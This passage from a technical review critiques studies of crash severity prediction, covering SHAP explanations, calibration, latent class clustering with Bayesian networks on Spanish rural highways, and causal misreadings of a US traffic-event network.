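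Overlap between predictors may also explain why an urban location raised predicted risk in a British model but lowered it in Ohio. Le (2026), in *Safety-oriented and explainable machine learning for KSI crash risk prediction*, used 503,475 British crashes from 2020 to 2024 to predict whether anyone was killed or seriously injured. The model uses boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The speed limit may already account for much of the danger of rural roads, so that the urban variable reflects only the remaining difference in risk. The British dataset also differs from Ohio's in that it contains only crashes in which somebody was hurt.

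Some of Le's other results show why a SHAP value is not a causal effect. Dry roads raised the predicted risk and bad weather lowered it, perhaps because people drive faster in good conditions. Crashes that police did not attend also had a higher predicted risk. Police attendance comes after the crash, so it cannot have caused the injuries. Le attributes the pattern to reporting or other post-crash events. He says that SHAP values do not imply causality and recommends using them to screen for risky conditions.

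An odd explanation can help reveal errors. *Interpretable machine learning for municipal road safety*, a study of Athens, used SHAP and found crash severity and mean fatalities among the model's most important inputs. If the model was predicting the severity of the same crashes, its inputs included the outcome it was meant to predict. That ranking would give an analyst good reason to check the data before using the model's risk map.

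### Four explanations of fatal crashes

*An explainable multi-task deep learning framework for crash severity prediction* (Xiao and Duan, 2025) combines driver, vehicle, road, weather and time data on 9,957 crashes in China's Shaanxi province, 732 of them fatal. Its neural network predicts deaths, injuries and property loss together. The three tasks share some layers, so what the network learns about injuries, which are common, can help it predict deaths, which are rare. Training penalises errors about deaths most heavily.

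To balance the data, they also generated artificial crashes in the rare classes by interpolating between similar real ones. The network's AUC for fatal crashes was 0.775 on the balanced data, 0.596 on the original data, and 0.486 on a public dataset from Addis Ababa, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The size of this gap is suspicious. AUC measures how often the network ranks a fatal crash above a non-fatal one, so changing the proportion of fatal crashes should not by itself raise it. Either the network learned more from the balanced data, or the artificial crashes were easier to recognise than real ones. The paper does not make clear whether the test data included artificial crashes. If they did, some test cases may have been blends of crashes from the training data.

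Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, warn that artificial records can fall where real crashes are sparse or where the boundary between classes is uncertain. Working with 1,477 crashes of automated driving systems, they screened artificial records with a committee of models trained only on real data before using the records for training. Le avoided testing on artificial crashes by adding them only to the training data. His model's AUC on real crashes was 0.664, though for a different outcome in a different country.

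Xiao and Duan compared SHAP with three other ways of ranking features. Selective layer-wise relevance propagation traces the network's output back through its layers. LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions around a single crash. Random forest importance measures how much each feature helps a separate set of decision trees to sort the outcomes. For fatal crashes, the methods ranked these factors highest:

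| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | High blood alcohol | Abnormal vehicle safety status | No safety device, such as a seat belt |
| Relevance propagation | Bad road condition | Night-time | Wet road |
| Random forest importance | Driving experience | Type of road segment | Type of vehicle |
| LIME | Age of 29 or under | Road markings and traffic lights | Driving experience of 8 years or less |

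No factor appears in more than two of the four top-five lists. Some disagreement is expected, because the random forest is a different model and LIME describes one crash at a time. But SHAP and relevance propagation are both meant to explain the neural network, and their lists share only night-time and alcohol. They also differ on alcohol, since SHAP lists a high level and relevance propagation lists "nonuse". A road agency could use one list to argue for breath tests and the other to argue for resurfacing.

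Xiao and Duan conclude that SHAP is the most effective of the four methods, but they do not check which method's list best matches the network. They test several factors, including alcohol, for a statistical association with severity in the records. Those results would be the same if the network ignored alcohol, so they don't measure how faithfully each list reflects the network.

For one of the crashes explained individually, all five models correctly predicted one injury, but the explanation for each model gave a different leading factor: the intersection, the type of vehicle, an unknown road condition, the driver's inexperience, and the driver being male. A model can therefore make a correct prediction without the explanation for it being correct.

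Using SHAP, Xiao and Duan found that the model predicted a higher risk of death for sober drivers in good visibility. They suggest that sobriety may make drivers overconfident, but this is a guess because the dataset has no measure of confidence.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful and stable

*Calibrated and Explainable Gradient Boosting for Road Traffic Crash Severity Prediction* (2026) goes further by testing the explanations themselves. Its framework, SAE-XCrash, compares five classifiers on 7.0 million records from US-Accidents, which grades severity by traffic disruption, and about 1.01 million from the British police. The researchers found that severity grading in US-Accidents had changed over time, so they counted only the highest grade as positive. They split the data by date, which is closer to real use than a random split because agencies must predict future crashes.

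A deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much worse the model performs. If the explanation is faithful, removing these features should reduce performance more than removing others. An insertion test adds the top features first and measures how quickly performance recovers. In the deletion test, the faithfulness gap was at least 0.066 at every number of features removed, above the required 0.05. The insertion gap was statistically significant once more than a tenth of the features had been added. A single score combining the deletion results was only borderline, which the paper attributes to the model's low overall performance compressing the scale.

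This is reasonable evidence that SHAP identified features these models used, but it does not show that every SHAP value was right or that the features were ranked correctly. Overlapping features also complicate deletion tests, because a model that loses the speed limit may recover much of the same information from the road class.

The researchers also added small random changes to the inputs to see whether the explanations stayed the same. The explanations were stable under very small changes but less stable under changes of a realistic size, mainly in map cells with few recorded crashes. This is a problem because agencies depend on risk models most at sites with few past crashes.

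### Whether the prediction is right

A faithful explanation can accompany a wrong prediction. SAE-XCrash's area under the precision–recall curve is about 0.13. This measure is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, so at a typical setting most of the model's crash warnings would be false alarms. SHAP would produce an explanation for each false alarm, just as it would for a correct warning.

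Agencies that rank sites by risk also need calibrated probabilities. When a calibrated model assigns crashes a 20% risk of being severe, about 20% of them are severe. Expected calibration error groups similar predictions, compares the average prediction in each group with the share of crashes that were severe, and averages the differences.

SAE-XCrash reduced this error by 97.3% with isotonic calibration, which replaces the model's scores with observed frequencies without giving a higher score a lower probability. This largely preserves the order of the crashes, so the model's ability to tell them apart hardly changed. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gave every crash the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but could not rank them.

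Le's Brier score of 0.190 does not support his description of the predicted probabilities as reliable. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In his data, 23.3% of crashes killed or seriously injured someone, so giving every crash a risk of 23.3% would score better, at about 0.179 (0.233 × 0.767).

His threshold results support the same conclusion. Of the crashes the model rated at 50% risk or higher, only 36.6% killed or seriously injured someone. If the probabilities were calibrated, the share would be at least half. A likely cause is that artificial crash records had raised the share of severe cases in the training data to about 50%. Recalibrating on real crashes could fix this without changing the ranking of crashes.

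At Le's recommended threshold of 0.35, the model finds 60.5% of severe crashes, and 32.8% of the crashes it flags are severe. The boosted model had an AUC of 0.664, compared with 0.636 for logistic regression. It ranks crashes slightly better, but it is a black box, so an agency would have to decide whether the improvement justifies using a second method to explain its predictions.

SAE-XCrash also tested whether a model trained in one country works in another. The researchers applied it unchanged, then with its probabilities recalibrated, and finally after full retraining. Patterns in time transferred smoothly, but memorised locations were the main obstacle, because knowing which map cells are dangerous in Texas doesn't help predict severity in Yorkshire. SHAP can correctly show that such a model relies on location, but an engineer can't learn from this what is wrong with the road. Severity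 also means disruption in the American data and injury in the British data, so some of the difficulty may come from the labels.

### Crash reports as text

Language models can use written descriptions as well as coded fields, and may work in new places without retraining. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Traffic Crash Pattern Prediction and Safety Interventions*, turned 58,903 crash records from Washington State and Illinois into text and fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model, on them. On injury severity in Illinois, the smaller version of their system, TrafficSafe, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.571, compared with 0.404 for the best conventional model. Without further training, it scored 0.487 in North Carolina and 0.493 in Maine. The researchers had balanced the test data in both training states, so TrafficSafe's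 precision on ordinary crashes could be much lower. To explain a prediction, they divide the text into groups of sentences and use Shapley values to measure how much each group changes the predicted probability. In one fatal crash, the work zone received 0.462 and the driver's blood alcohol 0.284. *CrashSage* (2025) instead scores individual words by how strongly the output responds to them, while *RaX-Crash* (2025) has a small language model write an account of a tree model's prediction. Zhao and colleagues show that TrafficSafe is more often right when it is more confident. For fatal crashes in Illinois, its precision was 97.61% when its confidence exceeded 0.6. This supports the predictions but not the attributions, which the researchers did not check with a deletion or stability test. It also does not show that the attributions are causal. The input text includes whether airbags deployed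 and whether anyone was thrown from the vehicle, and the analysis groups drivers whom police did not test for alcohol with sober ones. If police test more often after serious crashes, some of the effect attributed to alcohol may reflect the decision to test.

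## Injury severity on Spanish rural highways: clusters, then Bayesian networks

A model fitted to all kinds of crash at once can hide a factor that matters in only one kind, and a SHAP ranking of that model will hide it too. In *Analysis of traffic accidents on rural highways using Latent Class Clustering*, De Oña, López and colleagues (2013) therefore sorted accidents into groups, then fitted a Bayesian network to each. They believed they were the first to combine clustering and Bayesian networks in this way.

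The data cover 3,229 accidents on rural highways in the Spanish province of Granada from 2004 to 2008, each involving one to three vehicles. Eighteen variables from police reports describe the accident, the weather, the driver and the road. Each accident is classed as slight or serious, where serious means that someone was killed or seriously injured. About 44% were serious, so the two classes are much more balanced than in the Ohio records. One input is the number of people injured, which is known only after the crash, so the networks can describe past accidents but can't forecast new ones without changes.

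### Clusters described by probabilities

K-means needs a distance between records, and there is no obvious distance between "head-on" and "rollover". Latent class clustering avoids the problem by assuming that each accident comes from one of several hidden types. Each type has a size and a probability for every value of every variable, and the software searches for the sizes and probabilities that make the records most likely. The chance that an accident belongs to cluster k is then:

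P(k | accident) = size of k × product of P(value | k) over all variables, divided by the sum of the same expression over all clusters

The published figures can be used to calculate which cluster an accident probably belongs to. One cluster holds about 40% of the accidents, of which 15% are head-on collisions and 2% happen on roads with no usable shoulder. Another holds 20%, of which 29% are head-on and 99% happen on roads with no usable shoulder. For a head-on collision on a road with no usable shoulder, multiplying these shares gives 0.40 × 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.0012 for the first cluster and 0.20 × 0.29 × 0.99 = 0.0574 for the second. The other two clusters contain practically no head-on collisions, so the accident belongs to the second cluster with a probability of 98%. This result is easy to check by hand, unlike the output of deep embedded clustering.

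De Oña and colleagues tried one to ten clusters and compared the results using three criteria that reward fit and penalise complexity. All three criteria kept improving as clusters were added, but the researchers chose four because they judged that the extra fit beyond that did not justify the added complexity. They also report an entropy score of 0.987, where 1 means that each accident is assigned to one cluster with certainty.

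| Cluster | Accidents | Network accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, road with shoulder | 1,289 | 64.0% | 0.67 |
| Running off the road or hitting a pedestrian, road with shoulder | 681 | 58.0% | 0.61 |
| Collisions, road without shoulder | 650 | 58.9% | 0.57 |
| Running off the road or hitting a pedestrian, road without shoulder | 609 | 55.1% | 0.56 |
| All accidents together | 3,229 | 59.5% | 0.63 |

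These clusters are easy to understand, but an engineer could have produced much the same groups by asking whether vehicles collided and whether the road had a shoulder. Depaire, Wets and Vanhoof (2008), whose work on Brussels accidents was a model for the Spanish design, rightly argue in *Traffic accident segmentation by means of latent class clustering* that splitting by expert knowledge does not guarantee groups of similar accidents. In Granada, though, the algorithm seems to have found the groups an expert would have suggested.

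The entropy score may also be high partly because the accident form records some information twice. The method assumes that variables are independent within each cluster. Vermunt and Magidson (2002) warn in *Latent class cluster analysis* that when this assumption fails, variables with overlapping information get too much weight and the analysis can produce too many clusters. The Granada records have one field for the type of shoulder and another for whether it is paved. In the example, adding the second field would raise the probability from 98% to almost 100%, although it mostly repeats that the road has no shoulder. The number of vehicles also repeats much of the information in the accident type.

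### Fitting five networks

The researchers then fitted one network to all the accidents and one to each cluster. They used hill climbing, which adds, removes or reverses one arrow at a time and keeps changes that improve a score. Their score, minimum description length, is:

score = misfit + (K / 2) × log N

K is the number of probabilities to estimate in the network, and N is the number of accidents. Misfit measures how poorly the network fits the records. A lower score is better.

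The whole-data network has 33 arrows and the cluster networks have between 19 and 21. The cluster networks could have fewer arrows because accidents of one type are simpler, but smaller samples would also reduce the number. For example, using natural logarithms, an arrow that requires ten more probabilities adds a penalty of about 40 in the full data and 32 in the smallest cluster, a fall of a fifth. That cluster has 19% of the accidents, so if the relationship is equally strong there, the improvement in fit falls by about four fifths. Hill climbing may then leave out an arrow that it would have kept with more data.

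All five networks have an arrow from time of day to lighting, which is sensible, but the clustering had assumed that the two were unrelated within each cluster. The networks also have arrows from severity to twelve variables, including the month. Read causally, the arrow to the month would mean that the severity of an accident affects the time of year it happens. De Oña and colleagues explicitly reject causal readings, but they take the twelve arrows as a sign of strong correlation with severity. The records don't show a strong correlation for the month, since 46.7% of winter accidents were serious, compared with 41.5% of autumn ones. An arrow shows that the algorithm found a dependence worth including, but readers need the probabilities to see how large it is.

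### Whether the split improved prediction

The network built on all the data has an accuracy of 59.5%, which is modest because always guessing "slight" would be right for about 56% of the accidents. The four cluster networks average 60.0% when weighted by cluster size, so splitting the data raised overall accuracy by about half a percentage point.

The researchers did not query the networks for running off the road and hitting pedestrians, because these two networks performed worse than the whole-data network. But the severity of those accidents is harder to guess. About 60% of accidents with two or three vehicles were slight, compared with 50% of those with one vehicle, and the clusters follow this division almost exactly. The two collision networks average 62% accuracy, only about 2 points better than guessing, while the two unqueried networks average 57%, about 6 points better.

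Their reason for keeping the network for collisions without a shoulder is weaker still. Its AUC is lower than that of one of the rejected networks. It did better on the shares of slight and serious accidents identified correctly, reported as 78% and 71%. Accuracy is a weighted average of these two shares, so it must lie between them, but the reported accuracy is 58.9%. At least one of the three figures must be wrong.

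### Factors found everywhere and factors found once

To find important factors, de Oña and colleagues entered one value at a time as evidence and read off the probability of a serious accident. They called a factor significant if a serious accident was then more likely than a slight one. The table gives some of the results.

| Evidence entered | All accidents | Collisions, shoulder | Collisions, no shoulder |
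|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 66.8% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Head-on collision | 55.4% | 63.7% | 46.5% |
| View restricted by topography | 72.2% | 75.0% | 62.4% |
| View restricted by buildings | 51.7% | 57.5% | 41.1% |
| Road without lighting | 53.9% | 40.5% | 39.1% |
| Midnight to 6 a.m. | 51.2% | 41.3% | 57.7% |
| Road markings absent or deleted | 47.8% | 70.0% | 44.3% |

Accident type and sight distance passed the test in all three networks. Darkness without street lighting passed only in the full dataset. Missing markings, narrow pavement, unusual weather and more than two injuries passed only for collisions on roads with shoulders, and single-vehicle involvement passed only for those on roads without shoulders.

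A cut-off at 50% is not a test of statistical significance. In the whole data, having one occupant counts as significant at 50.08%, while having one vehicle does not at 49.83%. A simple count of all the accidents puts three of the cluster-specific factors above 50%: narrow pavement at 52.5%, unusual weather at 51.7% and a single vehicle at 50.4%. The researchers nevertheless say that nobody would have found the cluster-specific factors from the full database alone. The whole-data network had lowered these three figures, so splitting the data into clusters partly recovered information that the network had lost.

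For other factors, the network's estimates are close to the percentages in the records. In the records, 67.0% of pedestrian collisions were serious, and the network gives 66.8%. For unlit roads, the figures are 54.0% and 53.9%. A Bayesian network is more useful when a user enters several factors together, such as darkness, a narrow road and a young driver, but the study does not report any combinations.

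### What an engineer gains

Splitting the data into clusters helps identify which accidents are more severe on unlit roads. The probability that an accident on an unlit road is serious is 54% across all accidents, but about 40% in both collision clusters, which is roughly the average for accidents with several vehicles. The excess must therefore come mainly from vehicles leaving the road or hitting pedestrians. An engineer considering street lights should look at bends and places where people walk along the road, whereas the whole-data network alone might lead her to expect lights to make every kind of accident less severe. Unfortunately, the researchers did not query the networks for the two clusters that contain these accidents.

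The Brussels study gives better evidence that separate models can differ in useful ways. Depaire and colleagues divided 4,028 accidents between two road users into seven clusters and fitted a logit model, a standard regression for categories, to the full data and to each cluster. The cluster models together differed significantly from the full model in a statistical test. At crossroads with traffic lights, a normal road surface, rather than a wet or snowy one, lowered the probability of slight injury by 19%, an effect that was not significant in the full data. Some effects changed direction. For example, being female raised a road user's probability of slight injury overall but lowered it in accidents involving motorcycles and bicycles.

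The Granada recommendations are more doubtful. The researchers suggest repainting markings on roads with shoulders, because 70% of collisions on such roads were serious when markings were missing. But roads without markings probably differ in other ways too, such as maintenance and speed. The network's arrows are not causal, so it cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of paint. Still, the difference between this 70% and the 44% on roads without shoulders is specific enough for an engineer to investigate.

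### What small samples lose

De Oña and colleagues warn readers to interpret the networks for the three smaller clusters carefully. The pedestrian result shows why, because pedestrian collisions round to 0% of both collision clusters, which means at most six accidents in the larger cluster and three in the smaller.

The probabilities suggest even fewer accidents. Software often adds half an accident to each count so that no probability becomes zero. With this correction, three serious accidents and no slight ones would give 3.5 / 4 = 87.5%, and two serious accidents and no slight ones would give 2.5 / 3 = 83.3%. These match the published figures for the two clusters. For views restricted by topography on roads without shoulders, the study reports 62.4%, and two serious accidents and one slight one would give 62.5%. The study does not publish the counts.

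This undermines the claim that accident type and sight distance matter everywhere. On roads without shoulders, head-on collisions fall below the 50% cut-off, so accident type passes only because of the pedestrian accidents. Sight distance passes only because of topography, which restricted the view in six accidents in the entire dataset. Both results could depend on two or three crashes. The advice to protect pedestrians with barriers has firmer support, because the full data contain 100 pedestrian collisions, 67 of them serious.

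The sight-distance labels may also be wrong. *Analysis of traffic accident injury severity on Spanish rural highways* (de Oña, Mujalli and Calvo, 2011), an earlier study of the same province, counted 337 accidents with a view restricted by topography and 1,129 with an unrestricted view, out of 1,536. The 2013 study has more than twice as many accidents but only 6 and 13 in the same two categories. It puts 530 under "building" and 2,651 under "other". It also lists 2,012 accidents at dusk and 197 in daylight, which is hard to believe. The labels have probably shifted, so "building" may mean topography. If so, the advice to check visibility where buildings stand close to the road would send engineers to the wrong places. The 2011 study did not find sight distance important. In its data, 44.5% of the accidents with views restricted by topography were serious, the same share as among all accidents.

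Publishing the number of accidents behind each probability would make both the tiny samples and the doubtful labels much easier to notice.

### Later versions of the design

Some later studies kept the clustering but not the Bayesian networks. *Analysis of Traffic Accidents on Highways Using Latent Class Clustering* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2016) sorted 1,043 Chinese highway accidents into four classes. *Investigating key explanatory factors for safer long-distance bus services* (Rahnama, Cortez and Monzon, 2024) combined latent classes with regression and survival analysis to study weather and bus accidents. Griselda López, one of the Granada researchers, turned to decision trees in her doctoral thesis, *Analysis of Traffic Crashes' Severity Using Data Mining Techniques* (López Maldonado, 2013). She argues that trees and the if-then rules taken from them are easy for road-safety analysts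 to understand.

Others kept separate networks but split the data by a rule. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Key Factors Analysis of Severity of Automobile to Two-Wheeler Traffic Accidents*, divided 1,560 accidents in the Chinese city of Guilin into 848 for which the car driver was mainly responsible and 712 for which the two-wheeler rider was. Weather had the largest influence on the probability of death in the driver group, and visibility had the largest in the rider group. This split is easy to understand, but it depends on the traffic police's judgement of blame.

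Methods for finding the arrows in a network have also changed. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Causal relationship discovery for highway crash analysis using semi-data-driven Bayesian network*, compared their method with hill climbing and reported a more interpretable network that still fitted the data well. They count stability and transferability as parts of interpretability, which seems right given the Granada study, where a few accidents could decide whether a factor appeared.

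A 2025 study of mountain freeways in Yunnan, China, applied clustering to the outcome, using a Gaussian mixture to derive its severity categories. A Gaussian mixture is the version of latent class clustering for measured quantities, and it gives each cluster a bell-shaped distribution instead of a list of probabilities. The resulting categories group crashes that are numerically similar, so an engineer would have to check that the group labelled most severe contains the crashes she most wants to prevent.

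## A Bayesian network learned from American weather and traffic records

Yuan and colleagues built a Bayesian network from American weather and traffic records. They say that it reveals the main causes of accidents and predicts accidents about as well as black-box models. They read the network's arrows as causes, which the Granada researchers refused to do with their own networks. The study's method gives little support for the causal claim, and its results only partly support the accuracy claim.

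### How an earlier event becomes a cause

The data contain about 31.4 million traffic events that the map service MapQuest reported between August 2016 and the end of 2020. These include accidents, congestion, broken-down vehicles, blocked lanes and construction. The records of rain, snow, fog and other weather events come from weather stations at airports.

Yuan and colleagues pair events that started at nearly the same time and in nearly the same place. A weather event and a traffic event share a place if the airport station that reported the weather is the nearest one to the traffic event. They treat the earlier event in each pair as the cause and the later one as the result, except that traffic cannot cause weather. Much of this rule comes from *Short and Long-term Pattern Discovery Over Large-Scale Geo-Spatiotemporal Data* by Moosavi, Samavatian and colleagues (2019), who collected the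 original data. They allowed up to 300 metres between traffic events and up to 10 minutes between starting times, or 40 minutes for snow. Yuan and colleagues do not give their own limits.

An event that happens first and nearby is a reasonable candidate for a cause, but its timing and location prove little. If the feed lists a queue before the crash that produced it, the rule reverses cause and effect. The time limit also applies to when events start, so with a limit of 10 minutes, rain that began at four o'clock and was still falling at five could not be a cause of an accident at five. Moosavi and colleagues also required traffic events to be on the same side of the same street, since a crash on one side of a freeway does not slow traffic on the other. Yuan and colleagues mention only distance in their definition.

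Each row of the final dataset describes a short chain of events in two time steps. For example, if rain comes before a breakdown and the breakdown before an accident, the row has "yes" for rain and breakdown in the earlier step and "yes" for accident in the later one. The network has two copies of every variable, one for each step. Arrows can run from weather to traffic within a step, from earlier to later weather, or from earlier to later traffic. The researchers chose the direction of every possible arrow in advance and used the data only to decide which arrows to delete.

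### What the tests can remove

A chi-squared test compares the number of records in each category with the number expected if two variables were unrelated:

χ² = sum over all cells of (observed − expected)² / expected

Two yes-or-no variables form a table with four cells. The researchers deleted an arrow if its p-value was above 0.05, which for two such variables means a χ² below about 3.84.

In an invented set of 1,000 records, rain makes both breakdowns and accidents more common, but breakdowns have no effect on accidents.

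| Weather | Earlier breakdown | Records | Accidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Yes | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Rain | No | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Dry | Yes | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Dry | No | 480 | 144 | 30% |

Across all weather conditions, 66 of the 120 records with a breakdown are accidents (55%), compared with 384 of the other 880 (44%). The χ² is 5.5, so the arrow from breakdown to accident stays. Repeating the test separately for rainy and dry records would give a χ² of zero both times, so the arrow would be removed.

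The PC algorithm, which Yuan and colleagues used, normally makes these further tests. According to the review *Scalable Causal Structure Learning*, it tests each pair of linked variables while holding sets of their neighbours constant, using sets of every size. Yuan and colleagues set the size to zero, so they tested only whether two variables were associated and could not detect a common cause. Their results suggest that this matters. They found strong links from rain to both breakdowns and accidents, and reported that an earlier breakdown raises the probability of an accident by about 10%. The invented records show a similar rise, even though breakdowns have no effect on accidents in them.

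Running the full algorithm would help only with common causes that are in the data. The algorithm assumes that there are no others, and *Nonparametric Causal Structure Learning in High Dimensions* warns that ignoring unmeasured variables can make its causal conclusions wrong. The network has no variable for time of day, traffic volume or type of road. Time of day is an obvious candidate for a missing common cause, because Moosavi and colleagues found that most congestion patterns peaked in the afternoon rush hour.

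Yuan and colleagues also use χ² to measure how strong each relationship is, and one of their diagrams shows only arrows with a value above 10,000. But ten times as many records with the same percentages give ten times the χ², and in a million records, 10,000 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.1. χ² also tends to be smaller for rare events, so hail could make accidents much more likely and still have a thinner arrow than rain.

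### Accuracy in four cities

The researchers tested the network on 1,000 accidents and 1,000 other events from each of four cities. The task was to tell accidents from other events that the feed had already reported, which is easier to set up than forecasting whether an accident will happen. The researchers do not say whether they kept the test records out of the training data. In the table, they compare the network with a neural network that has three hidden layers.

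| Model and score | Atlanta | Austin | Charlotte | Dallas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, accidents | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Neural network, accidents | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Bayesian network, non-accidents | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Neural network, non-accidents | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Bayesian network, weighted average | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Neural network, weighted average | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

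The Bayesian network recognised more accidents in three cities, by a large margin in Dallas, but fewer non-accidents in all four. In Charlotte it labelled 69% of the non-accidents and 60% of the real accidents as accidents, so reversing all its answers there would have made it more accurate.

With equal numbers of accidents and non-accidents, overall accuracy is the average of the two scores. Across the four cities, it is 67% for the Bayesian network and 73% for the neural network. Without Charlotte, the Bayesian network is slightly ahead, at 74.5% to 72.5%. "Comparable" is therefore a fair description of the results for the other three cities, but hardly for Charlotte.

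The weighted averages are hard to trust, although they look much worse for the Bayesian network. In every city, the Bayesian network's average lies outside the range of the two scores it is supposed to combine, as one of the Granada accuracies did. The neural network's averages lie between its scores, but they imply that accidents made up only 12% to 22% of the test records, while the paper reports that half were accidents. The paper also calls this measure an F1 score, but the F1 score for accidents in Charlotte would be 0.52 on a balanced test, and the table gives 0.69. Until somebody explains these figures, they cannot show which model is better.

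The results for two other models further weaken the claim. A support vector machine, which separates the two classes with a boundary that can be hard to interpret, scored higher than the Bayesian network on both accidents and non-accidents in all four cities. Yuan and colleagues criticize its low weighted averages, but those also fall outside the range of its scores for the two classes. Logistic regression, which a person can interpret, came within 0.01 of the neural network's weighted average in every city. The results do not support the paper's description of its network as "state-of-the-art".

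False alarms would also matter more in use than in a balanced test. In the data Moosavi and colleagues collected up to August 2018, 8.9% of traffic events were accidents and 80% were congestion. If Atlanta had the same share of accidents, about 21% of the accidents the Bayesian network predicted would be real, compared with about 36% for the neural network.

### Why "almost 60%" is not the risk of driving in rain

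Yuan and colleagues show how the network explains accidents by entering one event as evidence and calculating the probability of an accident. The probability is almost 60% with rain and below 30% without it. These figures depend heavily on the sampling, because the researchers had discarded enough non-accident events to make accidents half of each city's records. The probability was therefore about 50% before they entered any evidence about the weather.

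A rough correction uses odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 60% means odds of 1.5, compared with odds of 1 in the balanced data, so rain multiplies the odds by 1.5. If accidents make up 8.9% of events, the starting odds are 0.098. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.147, or a probability of about 13%. The same correction lowers the probability without rain from 30% to about 4%. It assumes that the researchers discarded events at random, which may not be quite true, because they also describe a method that removes non-accidents that closely resemble accidents.

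The 13% figure is the share of accidents among reported events, so it does not measure how often drivers crash in the rain. The data leave out trips that ended safely and wet hours in which nothing happened. If rain doubled both accidents and traffic jams, the share would stay the same. To estimate the risk, an analyst would need to know how far people drove in wet and dry weather as well as how often they crashed.

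The missing uneventful hours may also explain why an earlier accident lowers the probability of a later one. The researchers suggest that congestion after the first crash may be the cause. That is possible, but a record of congestion also counts as "no accident". If nine jams and one further crash follow ten accidents, the earlier accidents will seem to make another crash less likely, even if they caused that further crash.

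The probability of an accident was almost the same in light and heavy rain. Perhaps drivers slow down enough in heavy rain to offset the extra danger, but the result could also come from how the records were selected and paired. Yuan and colleagues used this similarity to justify merging all levels of rain into a single yes-or-no variable, so a reader of the final network cannot examine the question further.

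### Observing a signal and installing one

Better sampling would not fix a problem with how the researchers use the network. Entering evidence shows what is likely at places where a condition already exists, not what would happen if an engineer changed that condition.

In a hypothetical town, half the junctions are busy and half are quiet. Busy junctions have more crashes, and the town has put most of its traffic signals there. A signal reduces crash risk by a fifth at either kind of junction.

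| Junction | Share with a signal | Crash risk without a signal | Crash risk with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 80% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Quiet | 20% | 0.02 | 0.016 |

Because half of the junctions are of each kind, 80% of those with signals are busy, compared with 20% of those without. The risks that an analyst would observe are:

With a signal: 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.016 = 0.0672

Without a signal: 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.036

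Junctions with signals have a risk of 6.7% and those without have a risk of 3.6%, so signals appear to make junctions nearly twice as dangerous. To find their effect, the engineer has to keep the mix of junctions the same and change only the signals:

No signals anywhere: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.060

Signals everywhere: 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.016 = 0.048

The risk would be 4.8% with signals everywhere and 6.0% with none. The town's present average is about 5.2%, so an engineer who trusted the first comparison and removed every signal would cause more crashes.

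A Bayesian network can give both answers if it has arrows from traffic to signals, from traffic to crashes and from signals to crashes. When a user enters "signal" as evidence, the software raises the probability that the junction is busy from 50% to 80%. To calculate the effect of installing a signal, the software must delete the arrow from traffic to signals, so that this probability stays at 50%. Without a variable for traffic, the network can give only the misleading answer.

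The engineer would not catch this mistake with a chi-squared test. With 10,000 such junctions, the χ² for signals and crashes would be about 50, so the arrow between them would easily pass the test. The arrow would also be correct, because signals do affect crashes in this town. The mistake is to read the observed difference as the size of that effect, as Yuan and colleagues do with the figures for rain and breakdowns.

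### What would justify a causal arrow

Expert knowledge can rule out arrows that make no sense and add common causes missing from the records. Wang and Wang combined experts' constraints with conditional independence tests on 2022 crash data from a Chinese highway. In their network, variables such as the season do not affect crashes directly, yet winter is still part of the most dangerous combination of conditions. This is reasonable because the season can coincide with cold or heavy traffic without itself causing crashes. A similar constraint could have prevented the arrow from severity to the month in the Granada network.

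Expert approval of a Bayesian network's arrows does not make every query causal. Carrodano (2024), in *Data-driven risk analysis of nonlinear factor interactions in road safety*, used an algorithm to learn a network structure from 26,746 Maryland crash reports and had experts settle the final version. She then entered one type of collision, between a vehicle turning left and an oncoming one, as evidence. The share of crashes in the dark without street lights rose from 8.76% to 15%. She calls this causal inference and concludes that lighting is the main risk factor at such places. The calculation shows only that dark, unlit conditions were more common among these collisions than among crashes overall, and 85% of these collisions happened in other lighting conditions. Drivers who turn left at night may also differ from those who turn left by day.

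Analysts can also compare places that are alike in every measured way, but an unmeasured difference can still mislead them. *Safety Effectiveness of High-Speed Expressway Signals* (Souleyrette and Knox, 2005) matched 45 Iowa junctions with signals on 55 mph expressways to 45 similar ones without. The junctions with signals had 0.97 crashes per million vehicles, 133% more than the 0.42 at the others. The matching was imperfect because the junctions with signals also carried 47% more traffic.

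For 12 junctions, the researchers had crash records from three years before and three years after the signals went in. The crash rate fell by 31.5%, from 1.11 to 0.76. Before they had signals, these junctions were more than twice as dangerous as the 45 junctions in the comparison group, which suggests that the state put signals where crashes were common.

A before-and-after comparison can also mislead. If an agency treats a junction after a few unusually bad years, crashes will probably fall even if the treatment does nothing. This is called regression to the mean. The empirical Bayes method reduces this error by combining each junction's record with the average for similar junctions. (Despite its name, it does not involve a Bayesian network.) This adjustment reduced the estimated fall in the crash rate to about 20%. However, the estimate comes from only twelve junctions, and Souleyrette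 and Knox mention in a footnote that a similar analysis of 50 mph roads found a 74% increase.

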